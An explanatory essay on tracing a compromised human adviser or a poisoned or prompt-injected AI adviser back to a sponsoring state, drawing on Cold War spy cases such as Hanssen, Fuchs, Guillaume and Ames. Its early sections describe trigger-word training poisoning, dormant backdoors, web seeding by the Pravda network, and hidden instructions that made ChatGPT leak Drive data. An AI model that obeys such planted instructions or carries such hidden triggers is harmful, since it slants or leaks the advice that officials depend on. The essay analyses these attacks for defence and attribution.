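# Tracing a compromised human source and a poisoned or prompt-injected AI adviser to a sponsoring state

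## What it means to attribute a compromised adviser

Attribution, in intelligence and security work, means working out who is responsible for a hostile act when they have tried to stay hidden. Investigators attribute assassinations and missile strikes as well as computer intrusions. Counterintelligence services have long had to do the same with spies. When a government learns that a trusted adviser has been working for another state, it has to find out which one. More recently, officials have begun to take advice from language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to questions. A foreign state that can manipulate those replies gains part of what it would gain from a spy inside the government. The targeted government must then identify the state responsible, as it would with a spy, but from different evidence.

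A human source is a person inside or close to a government who supplies it with information or advice, such as an analyst, a diplomat or an outside expert whom ministers consult. The source is compromised when he or she secretly serves another state, called the sponsor. The sponsor usually works through a handler, an intelligence officer who directs, pays and communicates with the source.

An AI adviser is a language model that officials consult for assessments, summaries or options. An attacker compromises it by changing either what the model learns in training or what it reads when an official asks it a question, rather than by recruiting or paying it.

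### Three ways to turn an AI adviser

Data poisoning means placing material in a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic put the word "sudo", a computer command, into training documents so that the finished model produced gibberish whenever the word appeared; 250 documents were enough. A hostile state would want slanted estimates, which are subtler than gibberish, and the experiment does not show whether those can be produced as easily. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, adds that a poisoned behaviour can lie dormant until a crisis or a particular trigger. A poisoned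 model, like a recruited analyst, could therefore give sound advice for years before giving slanted advice.

Seeded content is pages or documents that someone publishes so that AI systems will train on them or retrieve them. In retrieval, an AI adviser fetches documents or web pages and bases its answer on them. The usual example is the Pravda network, a pro-Russian collection of websites and social media accounts. According to ExecutiveGov, researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found popular chatbots citing web addresses in the network. This kind of attacker publishes material without tampering with the model, and relies on the model's makers or its search function to pick it up.

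Seeding and poisoning overlap, since a seeded page may end up in a training set, and Hershkovitz uses "data poisoning" for both. The distinction matters for attribution because a model's operators may still have the address of a page it fetched this morning, but if it was trained on the same page two years ago, they first have to work out that the page influenced it.

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The carrier is the file, page, message or program that contains the instructions. ExecutiveGov describes an experiment in which researchers hid instructions in outside content, and ChatGPT leaked personal data from a Google Drive account when it processed that content. The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026) calls the technique a likely growing threat to American state and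 local governments, and reports that attackers are already testing it to steal information and gain access to networks. A security expert interviewed by Marine Corps Times compared such an attack on a military AI tool to having an insider confined to one room, who is still present but can reach less.

### A border crisis

Suppose two countries dispute a border, and one of them announces a large military exercise beside it. The other country's government asks its adviser how likely the exercise is to be cover for an attack. A sound reading of the evidence would put the chance at, say, 40 per cent. The adviser reports 10 per cent, and ministers do not call up the reserves.

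The adviser may be an analyst whom a foreign service recruited years earlier, or it may be a language model. Someone may have poisoned the model's training data, seeded the web with articles about how harmless the neighbour's past exercises were, or hidden instructions in a document that an official uploaded. The neighbour is the obvious suspect in each case, but a third state might want the two countries to fight. There may also be no culprit, because honest analysts and untouched models also produce bad estimates.

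Officials already use language models for work close to this. In December 2025, the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) announced a platform that gives the American defence workforce access to commercial models, beginning with Google's Gemini. By June 2026, over 1.6 million staff had used it, according to the department. Fortune (2026) put the figure at 1.7 million, out of a workforce of about 3 million, at the end of August, when the department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok. OpenAI lists policy document analysis, research and planning among the intended uses of its version, all for unclassified work.

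CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports that GenAI.mil bases its answers on files that staff upload and on the web, so outside text can enter through either. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* presents the choice of three models as a way to get a second and third opinion. Comparing their answers is a fair safeguard against a fault in one model, but it offers little protection against a planted web page that all three might retrieve.

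Civilian offices are also using more generative AI. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* reports a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers of American states and territories, in which 82 per cent said that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. Less information is public about adoption outside the United States. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) names Russia, China and Israel among the states adopting AI decision-support systems, a broader category of software than language models.

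One episode closely resembles the border crisis. In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays the story from CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard report. Aircraft were already in the air. Neither the Pentagon nor the command concerned had issued a statement, so the details rest on CNN's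 sources. Nobody has suggested that anyone tampered with the chatbot.

There is no known public case of a state corrupting another government's AI adviser. The nearest of the four poisoning cases that Hershkovitz presents is the Pravda network, which spreads its material openly for any model to absorb. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) describes a closer case, in which hackers put a fake request about a nuclear weapon inside a malicious script to try to trigger the safety filters of AI tools that analysts might use to examine it. The hackers were trying to obstruct an analysis, not to slant advice to a minister. The December 2026 breach of American agencies covered in Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) is less similar, because the suspected hackers used AI as their own tool. The lack of a public case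 is only weak evidence that none has happened, since a government could fail to detect one or have reasons to keep it quiet.

### Artefact, operator, sponsor

Attribution has three levels. The artefact is the thing that did the harm. In the border crisis, it is either the analyst's slanted assessment or the text planted for the AI adviser, which could be a poisoned document, a seeded article or a file with a hidden instruction. The operator is whoever made or placed the artefact, either the analyst and his handler or the people who wrote the planted text. The sponsor is the state behind them.

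Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, similarly divide the investigation of computer intrusions into three levels. Technical staff ask how the intrusion worked. Analysts above them ask what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker would mount it. Senior officials ask who is responsible, and why. Rid and Buchanan argue that uncertainty tends to grow at the higher levels, because investigators can determine from log files how an intruder got in but seldom what he wanted.

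Rid and Buchanan retell a case in which the evidence led from an intruder's online handle to a military unit. Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike, noticed an intruder using the handle "cpyy" in a series of coordinated breaches. Registration data connected the handle to a man named Chen Ping, who had posted photographs of military hats, equipment and buildings online in a folder called "office". Hartley used the photographs to identify a location in Shanghai, the headquarters of Unit 61486 of China's People's Liberation Army. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing, but they note that staff at two rival firms, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical of research into online personas.

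Linking an operator to a sponsoring state is easier when the operator works in a military headquarters. Governments can make it harder by giving the job to non-state agents, and *Honing Cyber Attribution* treats such delegation as a serious obstacle to holding the sponsoring state to account. Investigators may then know who planted a document but not whether a ministry ordered it, paid for it afterwards or merely approved.

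Confidence in an attribution falls with each link in the chain. Suppose investigators are 95 per cent sure that a hidden instruction caused the false estimate in the border crisis. If it did, they are 80 per cent sure that a certain group planted it, and if the group did, 70 per cent sure that it was working for the neighbour. They can then be only about 53 per cent sure of the whole chain. An intercepted order from the neighbour's capital would change this calculation immediately, because it is direct evidence about the sponsor and does not depend on the earlier links.

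Rid and Buchanan use the word "aperture" for the range of sources that investigators can use. Their example is Moonlight Maze, a set of intrusions into the Pentagon, NASA and other American organizations that was discovered in 1998. Investigators began with digital traces, then added signals intelligence, human sources and past overhead images of suspected buildings. The added material allowed them to name the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Unlike an intelligence agency, a private company mostly cannot widen its aperture in this way.

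### Three errors

Game theorists have built a formal model of deterrence around three ways attribution can fail. One is a false alarm, which is seeing an attack where there was none. American officials would have made this error if they had wrongly taken the chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship for sabotage. Another is a detection failure, which is missing a real attack. In the border crisis, ministers might put the estimate of 10 per cent down to ordinary error and keep consulting the same adviser. Language models make both errors more likely because they make so many mistakes without any tampering that a government could dismiss a sabotaged answer as another of them, or, if frightened, see a pattern in the ordinary ones.

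Misidentification is blaming the wrong party for a real attack. Sometimes the attacker causes it deliberately with a false flag, an operation built to look like someone else's. Much of the evidence investigators rely on is easy to forge. American prosecutors found that a group of Chinese officers ran their servers during Shanghai office hours, with a break for lunch. Kaspersky's researchers drew inferences from Spanish slang in the code of an espionage program. Rid and Buchanan think both kinds of clue can be faked but are still useful as corroboration. In a game-theoretic study of blame, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examine when a mischievous third party or an accident can undermine peace between two states.

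Investigators can also blame the wrong sponsor without anyone deceiving them. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials who discover that a few Saudi Shia activists carried out the 2012 attack on the state oil company, Saudi Aramco. Prejudice might lead the officials to assume, without evidence, that Iran had given the order. They would then have identified the operator correctly but named the wrong sponsor. The same mistake would be very easy to make in a border crisis, when everyone already suspects the neighbour.

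### A matter of degree, and partly a political decision

Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution comes in degrees, and that investigators should state their findings in the language of probability that intelligence analysts use for other estimates. Much earlier writing on cyber security had treated attribution as a technical problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. An honest finding in the border crisis might be that a certain group very probably planted the document and that the neighbour probably directed it. Those are two judgements held with different confidence, and a minister who hears only "the neighbour did it" can't tell them apart.

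Their best-known line is that "attribution is what states make of it". They mean that attribution depends partly on governments' choices, not that governments may blame whomever they like. A government puts more people and money into an inquiry when the attack does more damage and the political stakes are higher, and an intrusion that seems harmless may get no inquiry at all. In the border crisis, a slightly low estimate does no visible damage until the exercise turns into an invasion, so it may not be investigated before then. Governments also decide when the evidence is good enough to act on, a threshold no laboratory can set for them. A standard that would do for expelling a diplomat might be far too low for a military response.

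Public attribution is a government's open statement that a named state is responsible, and governments choose how explicit to make it. In October 2012 the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described the attack on Saudi Aramco in a speech and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later, without connecting the two. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five serving Chinese officers by name and specified which firms they had stolen from and when. Publishing such detail can expose the sources behind it, but Rid and Buchanan think governments hold back too much, because detail makes an accusation more credible and lets outsiders test and improve it.

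Rid and Buchanan are fairly optimistic overall, and Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, agrees that states have attributed much of the significant activity in cyberspace. But Rid and Buchanan took nearly all their examples from reports that security companies had chosen to publish, which favours investigations that succeeded. They also concede that the most convincing evidence in those reports usually came from an attacker's mistake or failure to anticipate what investigators would find. And they were writing about intruders, who have to break into a network and tend to leave traces there. Hershkovitz points out that a poisoner may never need to break into anything, and calls the forensic methods for poisoned models immature.

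The quality of an attribution also depends on the investigators' skill, the attacker's care and the time available. Rid and Buchanan warn that political events can move faster than the investigation. The Moonlight Maze intrusions surfaced in 1998, but the Defense Department joined the search only in early 1999. Ministers watching a military exercise on their border might have a week to reach an attribution.

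## Spies exposed by the sponsor's defectors, files and messages

The strongest evidence about a sponsor comes from inside its own intelligence service. An officer changes sides, someone sells a file, or codebreakers read a telegram between headquarters and an embassy. Investigators who obtain such material know the sponsor from its origin, but they often do not know who the spy is, because intelligence services use cover names for their sources even in internal papers. In the border crisis, a defector from the neighbour's service might confirm that it had a source in the assessments office without knowing which analyst it was. Investigators then have to identify the spy, usually by comparing the clues with personnel records, travel dates and lists of people who had access to the stolen secrets.

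A writer in The New York Review of Books argued in 1995 that it was hard to think of any important Cold War spy either side had caught without a timely tip. Similar evidence has come from Oleg Lyalin, a KGB officer who defected in London in 1971 before a mass expulsion of Soviet officials, and more recently from the leaked papers of the Social Design Agency, a Russian company that runs influence campaigns.

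### Defectors

Igor Gouzenko was a cipher clerk for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa. On 5 September 1945 he walked out with about a hundred documents. A newspaper and the justice ministry turned him away, and the Canadian authorities took him into protection only after Soviet officials broke into his flat to look for him.

The documents included telegrams by Colonel Nikolai Zabotin, who ran the GRU's agents in Canada. Several concerned a source called "Alek", who had reported on the atomic bomb and handed over a sample of uranium. In one telegram, Zabotin set out how Alek would meet a new handler in London. Alek was to be outside the British Museum at eleven at night on 7, 17 or 27 October, with a newspaper under his left arm. Zabotin added that Alek would be working at King's College in the Strand. This matched Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at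 the atomic laboratory in Montreal who was about to return to King's, and investigators identified him within days. They watched the meeting place in October, but nobody came. May confessed the following February, and a London court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

Gouzenko also spoke of a spy in British counterintelligence called "Elli". He knew about Elli only from what a colleague in Moscow had told him in 1942 and had no document to support it. The details changed when he retold the story later, and historians still disagree about who Elli was. Gouzenko was equally sure in both cases that the spy worked for the GRU, but only the telegrams contained facts that investigators could check against a staff list.

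Vitaly Yurchenko, a senior KGB officer, defected to the United States in August 1985 and told his CIA debriefers about a source whom the KGB called "Robert". Yurchenko did not know the man's real name, but he knew that the CIA had prepared Robert for a posting to Moscow and then dismissed him, and that Robert had met KGB officers in Austria in 1984. According to The New York Review of Books, CIA counterintelligence officials knew immediately that this was Edward Lee Howard. They had an earlier warning from September 1984, when Howard, who had just sold secrets in Vienna, told two CIA officials that he had recently approached the Soviet embassy in Washington with thoughts of selling secrets.

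The CIA waited five days before it told the FBI. FBI agents watched Howard's home in New Mexico, but they did not yet have the evidence to arrest him. One evening in September, he jumped out of the car at a bend while his wife was driving, and a dummy took his place in the passenger seat. He reached Moscow and never stood trial.

Yurchenko's other important lead took about three months to resolve. He remembered an American who had come to the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1980 and offered secrets from the National Security Agency, the US eavesdropping service. The FBI had recorded the man's telephone call to the embassy but had not identified him. Agents now played the tape to staff at the agency, who recognised the voice of a former colleague, Ronald Pelton. In an interview in November 1985, Pelton admitted enough for a court to convict him.

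### The KGB's file on Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen was an FBI counterintelligence agent who sold secrets to Moscow, with long breaks, between 1979 and 2001. With the KGB he used the name "Ramon Garcia", refused to meet anyone and did not reveal where he worked. The Russians apparently learnt his real name from American breakfast television after his arrest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Diamonds Are a Spy's Best Friend*.

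By 2000 the FBI had spent years investigating the wrong man, a CIA officer. It then began courting disaffected veterans of Russian intelligence who might have something to sell. One of them had access to the file on "Ramon" at KGB headquarters, according to the historian Thomas Boghardt in an interview published as LAist's *Robert Hanssen*. Boghardt put the price at 7 million dollars, more than ten times the roughly 600,000 in cash and diamonds that Hanssen received from Moscow.

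The American government has not confirmed the figure. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) is a public summary, and the details about sources remain in a 674-page version classified Top Secret. Published accounts also differ on whether one person supplied everything. In *CIA Agent Robert Hanssen Is Arrested for Spying for the Russians*, an encyclopedia entry whose title wrongly places Hanssen in the CIA, Cheek (2022) writes that an unknown person smuggled the file out of Moscow in November 2000 and that a former KGB officer separately handed over a plastic bag.

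The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants*, sworn in February 2001, explains how the material led to Hanssen. The spy left his documents at dead drops (hidden exchange points), wrapped in one rubbish bag inside another. The most direct evidence was an inner bag that the KGB had kept. An FBI examiner found two usable fingerprints on it and matched them to Hanssen. Time's *The FBI Spy* adds that the laboratory compared the prints with every set in the bureau's personnel files, so the examiners did not need to start with a suspect.

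About two minutes of a telephone call between the spy and the KGB also survived on tape. In the summer of 1986 a KGB officer put a package of money under the wrong corner of a footbridge in a Virginia park. The spy could not find it, so he rang a public telephone on 18 August. Aleksandr Fefelov, the KGB officer who took the call, pretended that they were discussing the papers for a used car. Two FBI analysts who had worked with Hanssen for at least five years listened to the tape, and both were certain that the voice was his. This is weaker evidence than the prints if the analysts already knew whom the bureau suspected, and the affidavit does not specify whether they did.

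The letters in the file didn't name the spy, but they contained details that matched Hanssen. In May 1990 the spy told the KGB that a promotion would mean more travel, and that month Hanssen moved to a job inspecting FBI field offices. In July 1991 the spy wrote that he had at least five years left until retirement, and Hanssen became eligible to retire in 1996. The spy also quoted a crude remark by General Patton that a colleague remembered hearing from Hanssen. He posted his first letter on 1 October 1985, and the postmark came from a Maryland county on the road between Washington and New York. Hanssen already had a job in New York but was in Washington on business at the time. In that letter the spy warned the KGB that few people held clearances for everything he was about to send, and that "as a collection they point to me".

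The locations of the exchange points were also evidence against Hanssen. The spy chose the first one, less than five minutes' walk from the house where Hanssen lived in 1985, and the two sides used it 17 times. A later one was about a mile from his next house.

Most of these matches prove little alone. Many officials travel after a promotion, and the FBI already had a name when it drew up the list, so it could easily notice whatever fit. The fingerprints do not depend on such selection, and the bureau then found evidence that the seller of the file could not have supplied. On 5 February 2001, agents searched Hanssen's office and found a memory card in his briefcase holding several of the spy's letters. The Los Angeles Times reported that some of these letters were also in the KGB file. Since there were copies at both ends of the correspondence, it is very hard to argue that somebody in Moscow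 invented it.

Hanssen received no scrutiny as a suspect until late 2000, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, and the investigation of him took three months. As late as that November, he told the Russians that hiding his identity was his "best protection against betrayal by someone like me". This kept his name out of the file, but investigators could still link him to a bag he had touched. In December, FBI watchers saw him drive four times past the park sign that he and the Russians used for signals. They arrested him on 18 February 2001, after he had left another package, and he pleaded guilty that July.

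### Venona and Klaus Fuchs

Intercepted messages can also expose a spy without anyone in the sponsor's service choosing to betray it. During the Second World War, Soviet embassies sent telegrams in a system that should have been unbreakable. A clerk used a codebook to turn the message into numbers, then added random digits from a page of a pad that existed only in Moscow and at the embassy. An eavesdropper cannot read the message if nobody uses that page again. But in 1942, the Soviet producers of the pads printed tens of thousands of pages twice.

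American army codebreakers began work on the telegrams in 1943, in a project later called Venona. If two coded messages, p₁ and p₂, were enciphered with the same page of random digits, k, the telegrams are p₁ + k and p₂ + k. Subtracting one from the other gives p₁ − p₂, which removes the random digits but leaves the two messages combined and still in an unknown codebook. Rebuilding the codebook took years, and most telegrams from the period remain unread. Analysts have never identified the people behind roughly half of the several hundred cover names for Americans in the telegrams.

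In the summer of 1949 the codebreakers read part of a telegram that the KGB's predecessor had sent from New York in June 1944. It discussed a scientific paper on separating the uranium needed for a bomb, which had come from a source called "Rest". FBI agents found the paper in American atomic files. Its author was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come to New York with the British team. This didn't prove that Fuchs was Rest, because somebody else could have stolen the paper. But another telegram showed that a courier had visited the source's sister, and Fuchs had a sister in Massachusetts.

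MI5, the British security service, received the finding that September. By then Fuchs was head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research establishment. MI5 tapped his telephone and opened his post but did not catch him spying, because he had already broken off contact with the Russians. It could not confront him with the telegrams without exposing the codebreakers. Fuchs had told a security officer that his father was moving to East Germany, and an MI5 interrogator, William Skardon, used this as a reason to question him about his loyalties. After several conversations Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and in March a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. He had been supplying the Russians since 1941. Once the codebreakers could read the five-year-old telegram, the investigation took about half a year.

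### An aide in the chancellor's office

Of these cases, Günter Guillaume's is the closest to that of a compromised adviser. The Stasi, East Germany's intelligence and secret police service, sent him to West Germany in 1956 posing as a refugee. He joined the Social Democratic Party, rose through it in Frankfurt and got a job in the chancellery in Bonn. By 1972, according to Persuasion's *Cold War Spies and Authoritarian Lies*, he was one of Chancellor Willy Brandt's three personal assistants. He organised Brandt's travel and accompanied him almost everywhere.

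The usual account is that old birthday greetings exposed Guillaume. The Stasi sent its agents coded messages by radio, sometimes with personal greetings. The entry *Guillaume affair* on Kris Yotam's wiki lists three such messages: birthday greetings to "Georg" on 1 February 1956, birthday greetings to "Chr." on 6 October 1956, and congratulations on a "second son" in mid-April 1957. West Germany's foreign intelligence service deciphered and archived them. In February 1973 an official at the BfV, the domestic security service, was working on three espionage cases involving Guillaume. The greetings matched the birthdays of Guillaume and his wife Christel, and their son Pierre was born in April 1957.

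The outline of this story is well supported. *Birthday greetings helped unmask master spy*, a newspaper report, quotes a diary entry in which Günther Nollau, then the head of the BfV, described the match. He had a motive to show that his service had done good work, but he wrote the entry on 27 May 1973, almost a year before the arrest, when there was no scandal to defend himself against.

Some details are uncertain. Nollau wrote that the messages contained only initials, which does not quite fit "Georg". Pierre was an only child, and German accounts give the wording as "second man", a joke about the second male in the household. Guillaume did not settle in the West until May 1956, so either the February greeting reached him on an earlier mission or the year is wrong. Deutschlandmuseum's *A spy at the heart of the West German government* dates the messages to 1956 and 1973, probably because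 officials made the connection in 1973.

The matching dates were also stronger evidence because the BfV already had a suspect. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year, the chance that a given couple matches both dates is 1 in 365 × 365, or about 1 in 133,000. Among ten million married couples, some 75 would match by accident. The son's birth cuts that number sharply, but searching the whole country for such a family was unrealistic in 1957. Once three other cases had drawn attention to Guillaume, the matching dates became very strong evidence. This evidence did not depend on what he had told Brandt, so the BfV could have identified him the same way even if all his advice had been sound.

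Brandt learnt in May 1973 that Guillaume was suspected of spying but kept him as an aide for almost another year, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Guillaume Affair (April/May 1974)*. The BfV wanted proof that would stand up in court. That summer Guillaume joined the Brandts on holiday in Norway, where, by his own later account, he collected a briefcase of papers that included letters from President Nixon on nuclear strategy. When the police came to arrest him on 24 April 1974, he volunteered that he was an East German officer and worked for the Stasi. Brandt resigned two weeks later. The Bundestag's parliamentary inquiry report, *Drucksache 7/3246*, also covers failings in the BfV's security checks on Guillaume before the chancellery hired him.

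### Planted and exaggerating defectors

A sponsor can send a false defector to mislead the other side, and a genuine defector has reason to embellish, because his hosts need him less once he has told them what he knows. Anatoli Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in 1961, persuaded James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, that the KGB had spies everywhere. Angleton came to believe that the defectors who followed Golitsyn were frauds. The CIA confined one of them, Yuri Nosenko, for more than three years while interrogators tried to make him say he was a false defector.

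The suspicion spread to two Soviet officials at the United Nations who were informing the FBI under the code names Fedora and Tophat. Fedora had supported Nosenko's story, so anyone who thought Nosenko false had to doubt Fedora too. The New York Review of Books reports that by 1983 both the FBI and the CIA had concluded that the two men were plants sent to make Soviet missiles look less accurate than they were. It links that conclusion to the American arms build-up under President Reagan. The Russians later learnt from Aldrich Ames, their spy in the CIA, that Tophat had been working for the Americans, and they arrested and executed Tophat. The execution is strong evidence that Tophat was genuine. It also reopened the question of whether Fedora was genuine, because Tophat had supported Fedora's most important claims.

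Yurchenko's case is still disputed. In November 1985, three months after he arrived, he slipped away from his CIA escort and went back to the Russians. The CIA has maintained that he was a real defector who changed his mind. Sceptics point out that the two spies he exposed had both left their agencies, so losing them would have done Moscow little harm, and that Howard was a convenient explanation for the loss of agents whom Ames was betraying at the time. Even if the sceptics are right, what Yurchenko said about Howard and Pelton was true. Investigators can check a defector's description of a spy without first deciding whether they trust the defector, but a claim that there are no other spies is harder to check.

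The debriefing may also leak. Ames was one of the officers who questioned Yurchenko. After another KGB officer, Viktor Gundarev, defected in February 1986, FBI staff showed him a photograph of Viktor Cherkashin. Cherkashin was the Soviet counterintelligence chief in Washington and had received Hanssen's first letter. According to the FBI affidavit, Hanssen told the KGB about the photograph that June and wondered whether the Americans had found out that Cherkashin was running an important agent.

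### Evidence that governments cannot show in court

Decrypted messages are especially hard for prosecutors to use. In 1956 Alan Belmont, a senior FBI official, explained in an internal memorandum why the bureau should not use Venona at trial. A court might reject the telegrams as hearsay. If it admitted them, codebreakers would have to testify about their methods, and defence lawyers could demand to examine messages that the government had been unable to read. The texts were also full of gaps, and matching a cover name to a defendant relied on an analyst's judgement.

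Venona telegrams described a source whose job and move from New York to Washington matched those of Judith Coplon, an analyst at the American Justice Department. FBI agents followed her until March 1949, when she met a Soviet official in New York while carrying secret material in her handbag. The agents told the court that their first lead had come from a confidential informant. Two juries convicted her. An appeals court considered her guilt plain but overturned one verdict because the agents had arrested her without a warrant and the trial judge had withheld wiretap records from the defence. She never went to prison.

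The British Foreign Office official Donald Maclean was never tried. In the spring of 1951 codebreakers learned from a message that a source called "Homer" had travelled to New York in 1944 to see his pregnant wife, which fitted Maclean and ruled out the other suspects. MI5 again needed a confession and spent several weeks preparing to interrogate him. Maclean left for Moscow on the Friday before the interrogation was due to begin.

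## Spies exposed through handlers, money and counterintelligence searches

A government without a defector or decrypted telegrams can still look for the traces that spies leave while they work. Somebody has to tell the spy what to steal, collect it and, in most cases, pay for it. Each contact involves the sponsor as well as the spy, so a single piece of evidence can point to both.

Many handlers work at embassies, posing as diplomats. The host government has a list of accredited diplomats and often follows the ones it suspects of being intelligence officers. If watchers see an official meet one of them in secret, they know which state to suspect. Handlers therefore like to use dead drops, which the two sides visit at different times. But each side still has to signal that it has left something, usually with a mark in a public place. Investigators who learn where the mark goes can wait to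 see who makes it.

Payments are easier to find than to interpret. Bank records may show that an official spends far more than he earns, but the extra money could also come from an inheritance or smuggling, and cash does not show which state supplied it. Codes and written instructions are more specific evidence. A spy may need a radio timetable or a list of meeting places abroad, which hardly anyone has an innocent reason to own. If the codes fit messages that investigators have already traced to a particular intelligence service, they also identify the sponsor.

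### The losses of 1985

In 1985 Aldrich Ames ran counterintelligence for the CIA's Soviet operations. He checked whether the agency's Soviet sources were genuine and safe, so he could learn nearly all their identities. He was also in debt after a divorce. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington on 16 April and left an envelope for the senior KGB officer. It contained details of two or three Soviets who had offered to work for the CIA, a page from an internal directory with his own name highlighted, and a request for $50,000. Ames believed the KGB already controlled these volunteers, so he thought he was selling it nothing of value.

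He received the money on 17 May. On 13 June, without being asked, he handed over several pounds of documents that identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. He later admitted that he did this partly to get rid of the people best placed to expose him.

Ames gave the documents to Sergei Chuvakhin, an arms control specialist at the Soviet embassy. The CIA had approved their meetings because it thought Ames was assessing Chuvakhin as a possible source. This gave Ames an official reason for regular lunches with a Soviet diplomat, which would have exposed most spies. When he stopped filing reports on the lunches, the FBI asked the CIA about the missing reports several times, but neither agency followed up.

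The CIA's sources soon began to disappear. Between September 1985 and January 1986, the agency learned that the KGB had seized three of its most valuable sources, all of whom Moscow later executed. By the autumn of 1986, as many as 30 CIA and FBI operations had collapsed or run into trouble. The speed of the arrests puzzled experienced spy catchers at the CIA, who assumed that the KGB would space out the arrests to protect any spy it had in the agency. Ames's handlers agreed. They told him they regretted the danger he was in, but their political leaders had felt they had little choice.

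### Other explanations

Edward Lee Howard, whom Yurchenko had exposed that summer, was an obvious suspect. He had known about some of the lost operations, but not about the three sources seized in the autumn. By July 1988 investigators had counted 16 recruited sources lost in 1985 and 1986. Howard had certainly known about three of them and might have known about seven more, which left six he could not have betrayed.

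The KGB might also have broken the CIA's codes. In late 1985 the CIA tested its communications to see whether the KGB would react. Such a test usually involves sending a false message that an eavesdropper would want to act on. The KGB did not react, but this was weak evidence that the codes were secure, because a careful eavesdropper might ignore the message.

A senior official then reviewed the lost cases one by one and concluded that each could have failed because of its own problems. This explanation was hard to refute, since anyone who rereads the file of an arrested agent is likely to find a mistake, but it required many separate failures in a short time. The CIA's inspector general later found that the investigators had never fully analyzed the cases that survived. Without that analysis, they could not tell whether mistakes were more common in the cases that failed.

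In December 1986 Clayton Lonetree, a Marine who had guarded the American embassy in Moscow, confessed to a relationship with the KGB. Another guard said Lonetree had let KGB officers into the building, where they might have read the CIA's records. Investigators spent months on this claim, but the other guard withdrew his statement, and Lonetree denied it and passed polygraph tests. By August 1987 most of the team had abandoned it. Ames, by then working in Rome, wrote to the KGB that the Lonetree affair would draw attention away from him.

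The CIA assigned only four people to investigate the lost cases, two of them retired officers, partly because it feared that a larger team might alert a spy. The team looked for patterns in the cases but did not draw up a formal list of suspects.

### Matching deposits to meetings

In November 1989 a colleague who knew Ames well told the CIA's counterintelligence staff that Ames seemed to be living beyond his means. Ames had little money when he left for Rome in 1986, but was now spending heavily on a house in Virginia. The colleague also knew that the family of Ames's Colombian wife, Rosario, was not rich. A CIA investigator learned that the house had cost $540,000 and found no mortgage. Treasury records showed two large cash deposits, from 1985 and 1986, and the conversion of Italian lira worth about $22,000.

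The investigator then left for a two-month training course, and nobody covered his work. When he returned, his superiors sent him abroad to follow other leads. He had also recently spent a year investigating another employee with unexplained wealth, who turned out to have married someone with an inheritance.

In July 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on very limited information, that the family of Ames's wife was well connected and financially stable. Ames had been telling colleagues a similar story. He had also borrowed $25,000 towards a Jaguar, which made him look less rich. In April 1991 a polygraph had indicated deception when he was asked about hiding contacts with foreigners, but another examiner tested him four days later and passed him. The first examiner noted that he was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation".

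A joint CIA and FBI team restarted the search in 1991 by listing all 198 people at the CIA who had had access to the lost cases. The team gave priority to 29 of them, a choice its members admitted relied more on judgment than on method. Every member had Ames on a personal list of suspects, but some suspected other people more.

In 1992 the team obtained Ames's financial records. He and his wife were charging up to $30,000 a month to credit cards. Since 1985 his accounts had received about $1 million in wire transfers and more than $500,000 in cash, none of it from his salary. One investigator had been compiling a detailed chronology of Ames's activities, and many of the deposits lined up with his meetings with Chuvakhin.

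Until then, the money could have come from his wife's relatives, or even from drugs or emerald smuggling in Colombia. But those sources would not explain why it arrived around the times that Ames had lunch with Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat. Because Chuvakhin worked at the Soviet embassy, the timing was also evidence that the Soviet Union was the sponsor.

A rough calculation shows why such a pattern is hard to explain as a coincidence. The FBI eventually identified more than 14 meetings between May 1985 and July 1986. Suppose there were 14, and a deposit counts as a match if it came on the day of a meeting or in the next two days. Those days make up 42 of about 430, or roughly one in ten, so three unrelated deposits would all match about once in 1,000 times. The real evidence was weaker, because only some deposits matched and the team compiled no such chronology for any other suspect.

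### The arrest

By October 1992 the team had traced most of the transfers to Ames's Swiss bank account and was fairly sure he was the spy. The FBI took over the following spring. It tapped his telephone, put a tracking device in his car and searched his rubbish. In June 1993 agents found 144 classified documents in his office, most of which had nothing to do with his job.

That October the FBI searched Ames's house and found computer files describing his payments and secret communications. One file listed a mailbox in Washington as a signal site. A few days later Ames told his wife he was going to "put a signal down". He drove out early the next morning, and FBI agents then found a chalk mark on the mailbox. By late afternoon someone had erased it.

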